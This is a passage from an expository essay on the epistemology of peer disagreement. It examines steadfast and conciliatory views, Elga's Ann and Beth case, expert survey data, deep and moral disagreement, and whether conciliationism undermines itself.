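Catherine Elgin avoids part of this problem by focusing on *acceptance* instead of belief. She thinks we can't choose our beliefs, so arguing about whether to suspend them is like arguing about whether to be less than six feet tall. But we can choose what to accept. To accept a claim, in her sense, is to be willing to use it as a premise or a basis for action when trying to find something out.

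In *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness*, Kraay retells Elgin's story of Jack, a paleontologist who becomes a conciliationist. Jack stops accepting any claim that his equally competent colleagues dispute, and soon has very few premises left to reason from. If all paleontologists did the same, their research would suffer badly. Elgin concludes that when the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, it may be better for each to keep developing its own position. Each can regard the other as wrong but not irrational.

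Kraay defends her by citing research showing that groups whose members hold different views tend to solve problems and make predictions better than uniform groups or people working alone. Even looking mainly for evidence on your own side can be useful, because it divides the work. Each side finds the best arguments for its own view, and the other side tests them. Lougheed similarly argues that a researcher can have a reason to keep a belief that a peer disputes, because doing so may lead to new evidence and better arguments.

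But you can work on a theory without being confident that it is true. Suppose ten laboratories are looking for the cause of a disease, and exactly one of two theories is right. Everyone gives the first theory a credence of 0.6 and the second 0.4. A laboratory that works on the right theory has a 50% chance of finding the cause, independently of the others. If all ten work on the first theory, there is about a 60% chance that at least one will find the cause. If five work on each theory, the chance rises to about 97%. The laboratories do better as a group by dividing the work, even though they all agree on how likely each theory is.

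Kraay answers this reply with experiments on dissent. Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found in 2001 that groups with a genuine dissenter performed better than groups in which someone played devil's advocate. People who have listened to a devil's advocate may feel they have considered the alternatives, and become even surer of their original view. Kraay takes this to show that merely entertaining an idea is not enough.

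These experiments support Lougheed better than they support Elgin. The genuine dissenters presumably believed what they said, whereas Elgin defends only acceptance. The experiments also don't show that doubts would make a scientist a worse researcher, because someone who spends years on a theory she thinks is 40% likely isn't much like someone playing a part for an hour.

Even if belief does turn out to be necessary, a belief can be useful without being rational. A runner with a one-in-five chance of winning may train harder if he is certain that he will win. His certainty may be good for him and for the sport, but his evidence does not support it. Similarly, Giesecke's persistence could have helped other scientists to test the idea of a very low fatality rate without making it rational for him to believe that the rate was 0.1%. On the correct-support standard, only evidence about the virus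 and about his own reliability could make that belief rational.

Elgin's argument avoids this objection, but it also conflicts less with conciliationism than it first appears to. Jack could lower his credence in a disputed claim to 0.5 and still use it as a working assumption, but he could not tell a government that the claim is true.

### How scientists say they respond

Beebe, Baghramian and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent Perspectives on Expert Disagreement*, asked people how they see and react to disagreement among experts. They recruited 3,367 people between January and April 2017: climate scientists, climate policy experts, astrophysicists who study cosmic rays, undergraduates in Dublin and alumni of a university in Buffalo. The astrophysicists filled in a questionnaire about disagreements over cosmic rays, and everyone else filled in one about climate change. The table paraphrases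 four of the statements and gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree).

| Statement | Climate scientists | Policy experts | Undergraduates | Alumni | Astrophysicists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equally informed experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same data | 3.6 | 4.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.8 |
| I sometimes become less confident when equally informed people disagree with me | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 4.5 |
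| When an expert rejects the dominant view, I usually wonder how well informed they are | 5.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Disagreement can be good for the field | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.8 | 5.5 |

Only the astrophysicists leaned towards conciliating. Beebe and colleagues suggest that climate scientists are warier because so many people with a political agenda pose as experts on the climate, and because cosmic-ray physics has larger gaps in its data. Conciliationists can accept both explanations. Each person also answered about only one subject, so the climate scientists might be more flexible about others.

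Students and alumni viewed climate science less favorably than climate scientists did. On a scale from 0 to 4, the alumni rated the importance of political ideology in creating disagreement about climate change at 3.3 on average, while the climate scientists rated it at 2.5. For financial incentives, the averages were 3.2 and 2.1. The astrophysicists rated ideology at only 0.9 for disagreement in their own field. Since the non-experts had all been to university, the survey doesn't show what the general public thinks.

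People who thought the same data could reasonably support different conclusions were slightly more likely to say that disagreement lowers their confidence. Some philosophers would expect the opposite, because this view, permissivism, seems to remove one reason for conciliating. The correlation was only 0.18, so one answer accounts for about 3% of the variation in the other. Beebe and colleagues think both answers may reflect a general flexibility of mind.

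### Ann and Beth

The climate scientists' wariness resembles a strategy that Elga recommends for moral and political disputes. In his example, Ann and Beth are friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about whether abortion is morally permissible. They have also discussed whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about most of these questions.

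Elga asks what Ann should expect if she sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself. Her opinions on the related questions still imply that Beth has poor judgment in this area. So Ann does not think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion, which means she does not regard Beth as a peer. Beth thinks the same about Ann. The equal weight view therefore doesn't require either of them to move halfway toward the other's opinion. Elga uses this to answer the complaint that his view would force everyone to give up their opinions on controversial subjects.

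One worry is that this lets people dismiss anyone who disagrees with them often enough. Someone who thinks the Earth is flat will also disagree with a geographer about satellites, photographs from space and the honesty of governments, and so will think the geographer is usually wrong. If the flat-earther accepted the geographer's views on everything else, the geographer's opinion about the shape of the Earth would carry great weight. The more mistaken beliefs people held, the more reason they would have to dismiss those who could correct them.

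Elga's strategy also means that people will conciliate mostly with their allies. King notes that Elga himself observes that people tend to regard those who share their background beliefs as peers. Ann would have to take a fellow progressive's disagreement about abortion seriously, but could ignore Beth's.

This is also in tension with Elga's argument about horse races, which says that you can't conclude you are the better judge merely because a friend keeps disagreeing with you. Suppose Ann had started by regarding Beth as a peer, and they had discussed ten related questions one at a time. On the equal weight view, Ann should have moved toward Beth's view on each question, so she could never have concluded that Beth was wrong about most of them. Elga can reply that Ann already had settled views on all ten questions when they met, and so would have expected to be right in a dispute with anyone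 who rejected them. But then her low opinion of Beth rests entirely on views that Beth disputes.

Independence seems to forbid this if the real dispute is about the whole group of questions. Elga answers that if Ann sets aside her views on all of them, she may have too little left to form any definite opinion of Beth's reliability. She would then have no grounds for regarding Beth either as a peer or as less reliable than herself.

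Elga's strategy shows that Ann, given her other moral views, need not be moved by Beth's disagreement, but it does not show that those views or her opinion of abortion are rational.

### Does it help that true peers are rare?

King and Frances both think exact peers are rare in real disputes. To describe two philosophers who share all their arguments, King imagines a pair who read the same books, attend the same conferences and keep matching logs of the hours they spend thinking about free will. Even if they had the same evidence, they would need a good reason to think they were equally good at assessing it. The best evidence of that would be their track records, which are often hard to get.

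Even if rough equality is enough to make two people peers, King argues, a small difference in their evidence can matter a lot. Two detectives, Holmes and Mason, might share every clue except one, which only Holmes has and which proves that the defendant is guilty. They are peers on a loose definition, but Holmes can rationally ignore Mason's opinion. So a skeptic about controversial beliefs must choose between a strict definition, on which people rarely meet a peer, and a loose one, on which a peer's disagreement doesn't always require them to change their minds.

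However, the rarity of peers gives most people little reason to stay confident. Frances has argued that disagreement with someone *better* placed than you should also lower your confidence. As Cocchiaro and Trpin point out, if two people are not peers, one of them is presumably better placed, and the other should give way. But often neither knows who is better placed.

Suppose you think you and the other person are equally likely to be the better judge, and that when you disagree, the better judge has a 70% chance of being the one who is right and the worse judge 30%. Your chance of being right is then the average, 50%, the same as if you knew the other person to be your peer. Giesecke and Ferguson could both have reasoned this way even if they were sure that they were not exactly equal.

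King proposes a principle that covers such cases: your belief is not rational if you know that someone disagrees with you and have no reason to think you are better placed to be right. He finds this plausible but does not claim that it often applies to our most cherished beliefs. He leaves open whether the reason has to be independent of the disputed topic. If it does, Ann probably has no such reason, but if it does not, she can appeal to Beth's other mistakes and keep her belief.

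Katia Vavova argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Skepticism* (2014) that disagreement should worry you to the extent that you have independent reason to think you are likely to be mistaken. When two people disagree about nearly everything relevant, neither has neutral grounds for judging the other, so the disagreement gives neither a good reason for doubt. On this view, Ann should worry more about disagreeing with a friend who shares most of her moral views than about disagreeing with Beth.

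The choice between the two principles matters most when you have no independent information about who is more reliable. King's principle then requires Ann to give up her belief, while Vavova's lets her keep it. Vavova is right that Ann has not learned that Beth is reliable, but Ann has not learned that she herself is reliable either. It seems too generous to let her assume that she is just because the disagreement is so wide.

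### Disagreeing about what counts as evidence

Some disputes are harder still because the two sides disagree about how to settle them. Robert Fogelin, in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), used abortion as an example. Two people can agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating, when its brain becomes active and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about abortion. Fogelin thought that ordinary argument depends on a background of shared beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement, part of that background is missing, and he concluded that no argument can settle the matter rationally, though people may still change each other's minds by means other than giving reasons.

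Other philosophers focus on disagreements about what counts as evidence. Suppose one person works out the age of the Earth from radioactive decay in rocks, and another thinks scripture is a better guide to the distant past. The first can say that their method agrees with tree rings and ice cores, but the second doesn't trust those about the distant past either. The second can defend scripture by quoting it. Each defense will convince only people who already accept the method, or something much like it.

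In line with his view of the dean case, Feldman replied to Fogelin that two people can rationally resolve even a deep disagreement by both suspending judgment. They would resolve it in the sense that both would hold the attitude their evidence supports. But someone who rejects Feldman's account of evidence could reject this conclusion too.

Fogelin's conclusion seems too pessimistic for most real disputes. Someone who trusts scripture over physics about the age of the Earth usually still trusts physics when they board an airplane, and can consider why they trust it in one case but not the other. Ann and Beth can look for inconsistencies in each other's views. If Beth's argument against abortion would also rule out fertility treatments that she supports, her own views give her a reason to reconsider either the argument or her support for the treatments. Arguments like this may not produce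 agreement, but they can show that a position is worse supported than its defender thought.

As Kelly's stubborn skeptic shows, a failure to persuade doesn't mean that both sides are equally well supported. Two people in a deep disagreement can easily both meet the loose standard. One of them may well fail the correct-support standard, but they will disagree about which one because they disagree about what supports what.

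### Are moral questions different?

Moral questions, unlike factual ones, might have no correct answer. Beebe and colleagues mention philosophers such as A. J. Ayer, who denied that they do because there seemed to be no objective way to settle moral disputes. If he was right, Ann and Beth can disagree without either believing anything false, like people with different tastes. Their disagreement would be no evidence that either had made a mistake.

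A lasting dispute is weak evidence that a question has no right answer. In April 2020 nobody knew how many people had caught the coronavirus, but there was a definite number. People who argue about abortion rarely treat it as a matter of taste. If there are moral facts, nothing in the arguments for conciliating excludes disagreements about them.

Moral disputes lack an independent check. Antibody surveys could show that Giesecke had overestimated the number of infections, and he admitted it, but no comparable test could show Ann or Beth that she was wrong about abortion. So they can only compile a record of who has usually been right by scoring each other's answers against their own. Even if the rule for the friends dividing a bill also applies to Ann and Beth, they don't have the numbers they need to use it.

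This difference doesn't exactly match the one between moral and factual questions. Disputes about free will are not moral, and nobody can check the answers to those either. Disputes about abortion include some factual questions, such as when a fetus can first feel pain, and the lockdown dispute included a moral one, about how much harm to children's education is worth accepting to prevent a death. Giesecke could concede his errors about the virus and still defend the Swedish policy partly because he valued open schools and voluntary cooperation so highly. It therefore makes sense for people who disagree about a policy to separate out the questions that evidence could settle. Like Giesecke, they may have to give ground on those questions without changing their view of the policy.

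## Philosophers who disagree about disagreement: does conciliationism undermine itself?

For about two decades, epistemologists who know the same arguments and respect each other's abilities have defended opposite views about how to respond to disagreement, and no empirical study could show who is right. Conciliationists therefore have to say what their view implies about the dispute over conciliationism itself.

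Dixon (2024), in *No hope for conciliationism*, states the problem as a short argument. In paraphrase, it runs:

1. If people who recognize each other as peers learn that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend judgment on it.
2. Philosophers who recognize each other as peers know that they disagree about conciliationism.
3. So they should suspend judgment on conciliationism.

Step 1 is a simple version of conciliationism, so the argument is a problem only for people who accept that view. They could deny step 2 by saying, as King does, that true peers are rare, but then their view would apply to few real disputes.

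On the loose standard, a steadfast philosopher who has thought carefully can rationally stay confident of the steadfast view, because his confidence fits with everything else he believes about disagreement. But a conciliationist who stays confident of conciliationism is ignoring her own advice, so her beliefs don't fit together. On the correct-support standard, whether either of them is rational depends on how much other philosophers' opinions count as evidence, which is what the two sides are arguing about.

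### False, incoherent or just hard to believe?

Critics have concluded that conciliationism is false, that it gives incoherent instructions, or that nobody can rationally believe it while the dispute lasts. Dixon's three steps support only the last conclusion. A claim can be true even if the evidence doesn't currently justify believing it, as when a whole profession wrongly rejects a sound proof. If every epistemologist came to accept conciliationism, step 2 would be false and they could all rationally believe it.

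The position is still awkward, because a conciliationist seems forced to say that conciliationism is true but that she shouldn't believe it. Dixon compares this to Moore's paradox, the absurdity of asserting "it is raining, but I don't believe it".

Some critics think that a conciliationist who disagrees with an equal about conciliationism will end up rejecting it altogether. In *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, Christensen (2013) imagines Connie, who has a credence of 0.99 in conciliationism, and Steadman, who is just as sure of a steadfast view. Connie thinks Steadman is as good a philosopher as she is, so she lowers her credence to about 0.5. But Steadman hasn't changed his, so they still disagree. If his credence in conciliationism is 0.01 and she keeps averaging their credences, hers will fall to 0.26, then 0.13, and reach about 0.04 after five rounds.

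Elga (2007), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, answers that Connie should move only once. She already knows that Steadman is stubborn, so she learns nothing when he repeats himself. (In the card example, Bob learned something when Ann repeated her credence because he couldn't predict that she would.)

Elga thinks the charge of incoherence is much more serious. Suppose the magazine *Consumer Reports* recommends only toaster X, but also tells its readers to trust *Smart Shopper*, which recommends only toaster Y. Nobody can follow all of this advice. Suppose also that Connie has lowered her credence in incompatibilism from 0.9 to 0.52 because able philosophers reject it. Talking to Steadman makes her doubt that she should have lowered it. If she raises it again, she violates conciliationism, but she does so because conciliationism required her to take Steadman seriously. Elga concludes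 that views on which you should conciliate about everything "stand refuted". They would be incoherent even if everybody accepted them, because people *could* disagree about them.

Christensen points out that this argument has a gap, because conciliationism doesn't itself require Connie to move back up. She could stay at 0.52 while doubting the rule that put her there. But this would be level-splitting, as when Aisha trusts her fuel calculation while doubting that she should. Conciliationists can't easily accept level-splitting, because they think people should lower their confidence when they have reason to doubt their own reasoning.

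Connie's credence in conciliationism itself is also hard to determine. One proposal is to average the credences that the two rules recommend, weighted by how likely she thinks each rule is to be correct. Conciliationism recommends 0.5 and the steadfast view 0.99. If she starts out thinking the rules are equally likely, she should move to about 0.75. But conciliationism's recommendation now gets more weight, so she should move down to 0.62, then up to 0.68, and so on. Brian Weatherson worried that someone in her position would never settle. Matt Weiner replied that there is a stable point, about 0.66 with these numbers. Christensen still finds the method odd, because the more weight Connie gives to conciliationism, the lower her credence in it becomes.

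### Can the rule exempt itself?

Elga proposes conciliating about other subjects but not about disagreement itself. This looks arbitrary, since disagreement is a hard subject too. He replies by imagining a reader who complains that *Consumer Reports* tests toasters and cars rigorously but has ranked itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. The editors can answer that they couldn't consistently recommend a rival magazine while standing by their own ratings. Elga thinks that, for the same reason, any basic rule for forming beliefs must treat itself as correct.

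This explains why a rule might need an exemption, but it doesn't give Connie a reason to believe the rule. Even a magazine that recommended the worst toasters would have to rank itself first to be consistent. Steadman's view and the right reasons view are also consistent. Elga claims only that self-undermining doesn't favor these views over his own.

Christensen objects that Connie would have to be certain of a view she reached by ordinary, fallible philosophical reasoning. She would have to think, without independent grounds, that she is unusually reliable on this one topic or that she got lucky while abler philosophers did not. If she argued that she must be right because the arguments really do support her view, she would be reasoning in the way Independence forbids.

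In 2015, John Pittard defended the exemption differently. If Connie drops to 0.5, she defers to Steadman's opinion, but only by following a rule that he rejects. If she stays at 0.99, she reasons as he thinks people should, but doesn't defer to his opinion. She therefore stands firm in either her belief or her reasoning. So if the point of conciliating is to defer to your peers, Steadman's disagreement gives her no special reason to lower her confidence in conciliationism.

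Blessenohl argues in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary* that neither Elga nor Pittard succeeds. Pittard's defense is weak if, as the napkin example suggests, people should conciliate because they might have made a mistake, not because they owe anyone deference. Steadman's disagreement is a sign that Connie may have misjudged the arguments, however she responds.

### Minimal humility

Christensen doubts that self-undermining can refute a principle, because some obviously sensible principles are self-undermining too. One is *minimal humility*. Suppose you think about a complex question for ten minutes and reach a conclusion. You then learn that many people, most of them smarter than you, have thought about it long and hard and independently and unanimously reached the opposite conclusion. According to minimal humility, you should become less confident.

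Hardly anyone would deny this. But if the question you thought about for ten minutes was whether minimal humility is true, and the smarter people all decided that it isn't, then by that principle you should become less confident of it. The same can happen with the principle that you should doubt a philosophical opinion if you discover that someone brainwashed you into holding it, since that principle could itself be the opinion you were brainwashed into holding.

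Moderately steadfast views, such as Kelly's total evidence view, face the problem too, because they give some weight to other people's opinions. A view on which disagreement never matters would avoid the problem, but it would also allow a severely sleep-deprived doctor to stay just as sure of her diagnosis after learning that many rested colleagues had read the same test results and disagreed.

This comparison is a good reply to the charge of incoherence, since an argument that refuted minimal humility would prove too much. It is a weaker reply to Dixon's three steps, because many able epistemologists reject conciliationism. We can go on believing in minimal humility because no crowd of experts actually rejects it. According to Dixon, Christensen relied on this kind of comparison in 2009 but later decided that it didn't fully answer the challenge.

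By 2013, Christensen accepted that conciliationists will sometimes face a conflict between rational ideals, as Aisha does. Someone who has good evidence against the ideals themselves may be unable to satisfy them all. Christensen thinks the ideals can still be correct, just as a promise can still count for something when you have to break it to keep another. He responds to the worry that this could excuse any incoherence by saying that such conflicts arise only when people critically examine their own thinking. That limit is reasonable, but it doesn't entitle Connie to be confident of conciliationism.

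### Dixon's case against every reply

Dixon argues that no reply is likely to help, because philosophers will dispute it. Any defense of conciliationism needs premises. If peers disagree about one of them, conciliationists should suspend judgment on it and so can't rely on it. Elga's defense fails this test because other philosophers, including conciliationists, reject parts of it, and it fails even if their objections are bad.

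Some conciliationists accept the problem but hope it is temporary. Dixon thinks it is permanent, and cites surveys by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which philosophers divided fairly evenly on many of the main questions in their subject.

Dixon concludes that conciliationists should believe that their view is probably *false*, not merely suspend judgment on it. His argument relies on the principle that you should disbelieve a theory if you aren't justified in believing it and have good reason to think that you almost certainly never will be. This principle seems much too strong. Nobody will ever be justified in believing that Julius Caesar had an even number of hairs when he died, but that is no reason to believe the number was odd. The same problem arises for theories. If peers will always disagree about conciliationism, they will also always disagree about the claim that it is false,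 so Dixon's principle would require a conciliationist to disbelieve both.

In *More hope for conciliationism*, Martin Justin answers Dixon by rejecting step 1. He thinks conciliationists should talk about credences, partly because a rule about suspending judgment gives no clear advice when one person suspends judgment and the other doesn't. If people move to a weighted average of their credences, they can disagree and still end up fairly confident. Suppose eight of ten equally weighted peers have a credence of 0.85 in conciliationism and the other two have 0.05. The average is 0.69, which is enough for belief if the threshold is 2/3, but not if it is 0.9.

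Dixon had anticipated this kind of reply and thinks such cases are unusual. If the ten peers divided evenly, the average would be only 0.45. Someone could avoid that result by giving dissenters very little weight, but would hardly be a conciliationist. Justin claims only that a conciliatory view *can* survive disagreement about it. He is right, and this refutes the claim that any dispute among peers defeats the view. Whether conciliationists can be confident today depends on how opinion is actually divided.

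### How far does the doubt spread?

Dixon's argument works just as well if we replace conciliationism in steps 2 and 3 with the existence of God, the morality of abortion or almost any major claim in philosophy. So if conciliationism is right, many of the confident views people hold about philosophy, religion and politics are irrational. Kornblith accepts this about philosophy, but critics see it as a reason to reject conciliationism.

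The doubt arises only under certain conditions. Christensen assumes that neither side greatly outnumbers the other or has most of the ablest people, and that everyone states their honest assessment of the arguments. If one side has more people, conciliating can mean siding with the majority rather than suspending judgment. Suppose 100 philosophers split 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question where both answers were initially equally likely. If each philosopher is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is more than 99.9% likely to be right. If each is right only 51% of the time, the figure is about 69%. Philosophers learn from each other, so their errors aren't independent, and the true figure could be even lower.

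The disagreement also has to be actual, not just possible. Justin describes two copy editors who count the mistakes in the same articles. Both are right 80% of the time, and they agree on a wrong count 10% of the time. In the remaining 10% they disagree, and each is right in half of those cases. Before comparing counts, each editor has an 85% chance of being right. They know they might disagree, but the 85% already accounts for that. If they disagree, the chance falls to 50%, and if they agree, it rises to about 89%.

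Even where these conditions hold, people may keep many of their opinions. Two philosophers who disagree about free will can agree that a particular argument about it fails. They can also vote, worship and argue without being sure they are right. Elga and Vavova deny that conciliating leads to doubt about nearly everything controversial, largely for the reasons they give about disputes like Ann and Beth's. In *Who's Afraid of Disagreement about Disagreement?*, Weintraub also thinks it too pessimistic to assume that the equal weight view requires suspending judgment about contentious matters.

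The doubt can also end when experts come to agree. Geologists argued about continental drift in the 1920s, but most accepted it by the 1970s, and a geologist who had rightly been unsure could become confident. Philosophers rarely reach that kind of agreement, so their doubts may last much longer.

Rejecting conciliationism doesn't remove the problem unless other people's opinions count for nothing. Suppose you give your own judgment ten times as much weight as anyone else's. If you are certain of a claim and one peer is certain that it is false, the weighted average is about 0.91. If 100 more peers on each side are equally certain, the average falls to about 0.52. A moderately steadfast believer in God could therefore hold firm against one atheist but struggle to do so once she considers how many able people are on each side. She could avoid this only by giving her own judgment far more weight,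 or by finding independent reasons to discount the atheists.

### Defending a view you don't believe

If Connie shouldn't believe conciliationism, it may seem dishonest or pointless for her to keep writing papers defending it. Bryan Frances suggests using it as a rule of thumb while believing only that it is closer to the truth than its rivals. Christensen replies that this weaker belief doesn't help, because steadfast philosophers think *their* view is closer to the truth.

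Will Fleisher proposes an attitude he calls *endorsement*. To endorse a theory is to commit to developing and defending it during an inquiry, much like accepting it in Elgin's sense. You can endorse a theory you think is unlikely to be true, but not one you know is false. Since conciliationism is about belief, Connie could have a credence of 0.5 in it and still endorse it, hoping that better arguments will eventually settle the dispute.

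Dixon objects that philosophers also disagree about whether endorsement is the right attitude. Conciliationism then implies that Connie can't rationally believe that it is rational to endorse conciliationism. This is less damaging than it sounds, because she can sensibly spend her time on a promising theory while being unsure whether endorsement is the best attitude towards it. Similarly, Feldman's travelers can sensibly take one of the two roads without believing that it is the right one.

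Dixon means Lara Buchak and Elizabeth Jackson, who think you can keep *believing* a theory while lowering your credence in it. In Jackson's example, a reliable witness says that a bus from the Blue Bus company hit a pedestrian, and you then learn that the company runs only 5% of the buses in the area. Jackson thinks you may still believe the witness, even though your credence should fall. If the witness identifies the company correctly 80% of the time, whichever company it is, your credence should now be about 0.17. It is hard to see why you should believe something you think is 83% likely to be false. Buchak and Jackson accept that belief becomes unreasonable when your credence is low enough, but they don't say exactly how low that is. Dixon calls their view steadfastness in disguise because it lets people keep their beliefs after a peer disagrees.

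*Conciliationism and Fictionalism* recommends treating disputed commitments as useful fictions, an idea it takes from the German philosopher Hans Vaihinger. You might treat the Earth as flat when you draw a street map, though you know it isn't. Evidence for one belief is often evidence against its rivals, so people with opposite beliefs are in competition. But you may find one fiction useful while I find another useful, and neither of us has to change our mind.

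The proposal suits a philosopher who wants to find out where an assumption leads. However, the belief that a fiction is useful is an ordinary belief that peers can dispute, so conciliationism applies to it. Fictions also seem a poor substitute for many religious and political commitments. Connie can tell her readers that she is only exploring conciliationism, but a priest's congregation will normally assume that he believes what he preaches.
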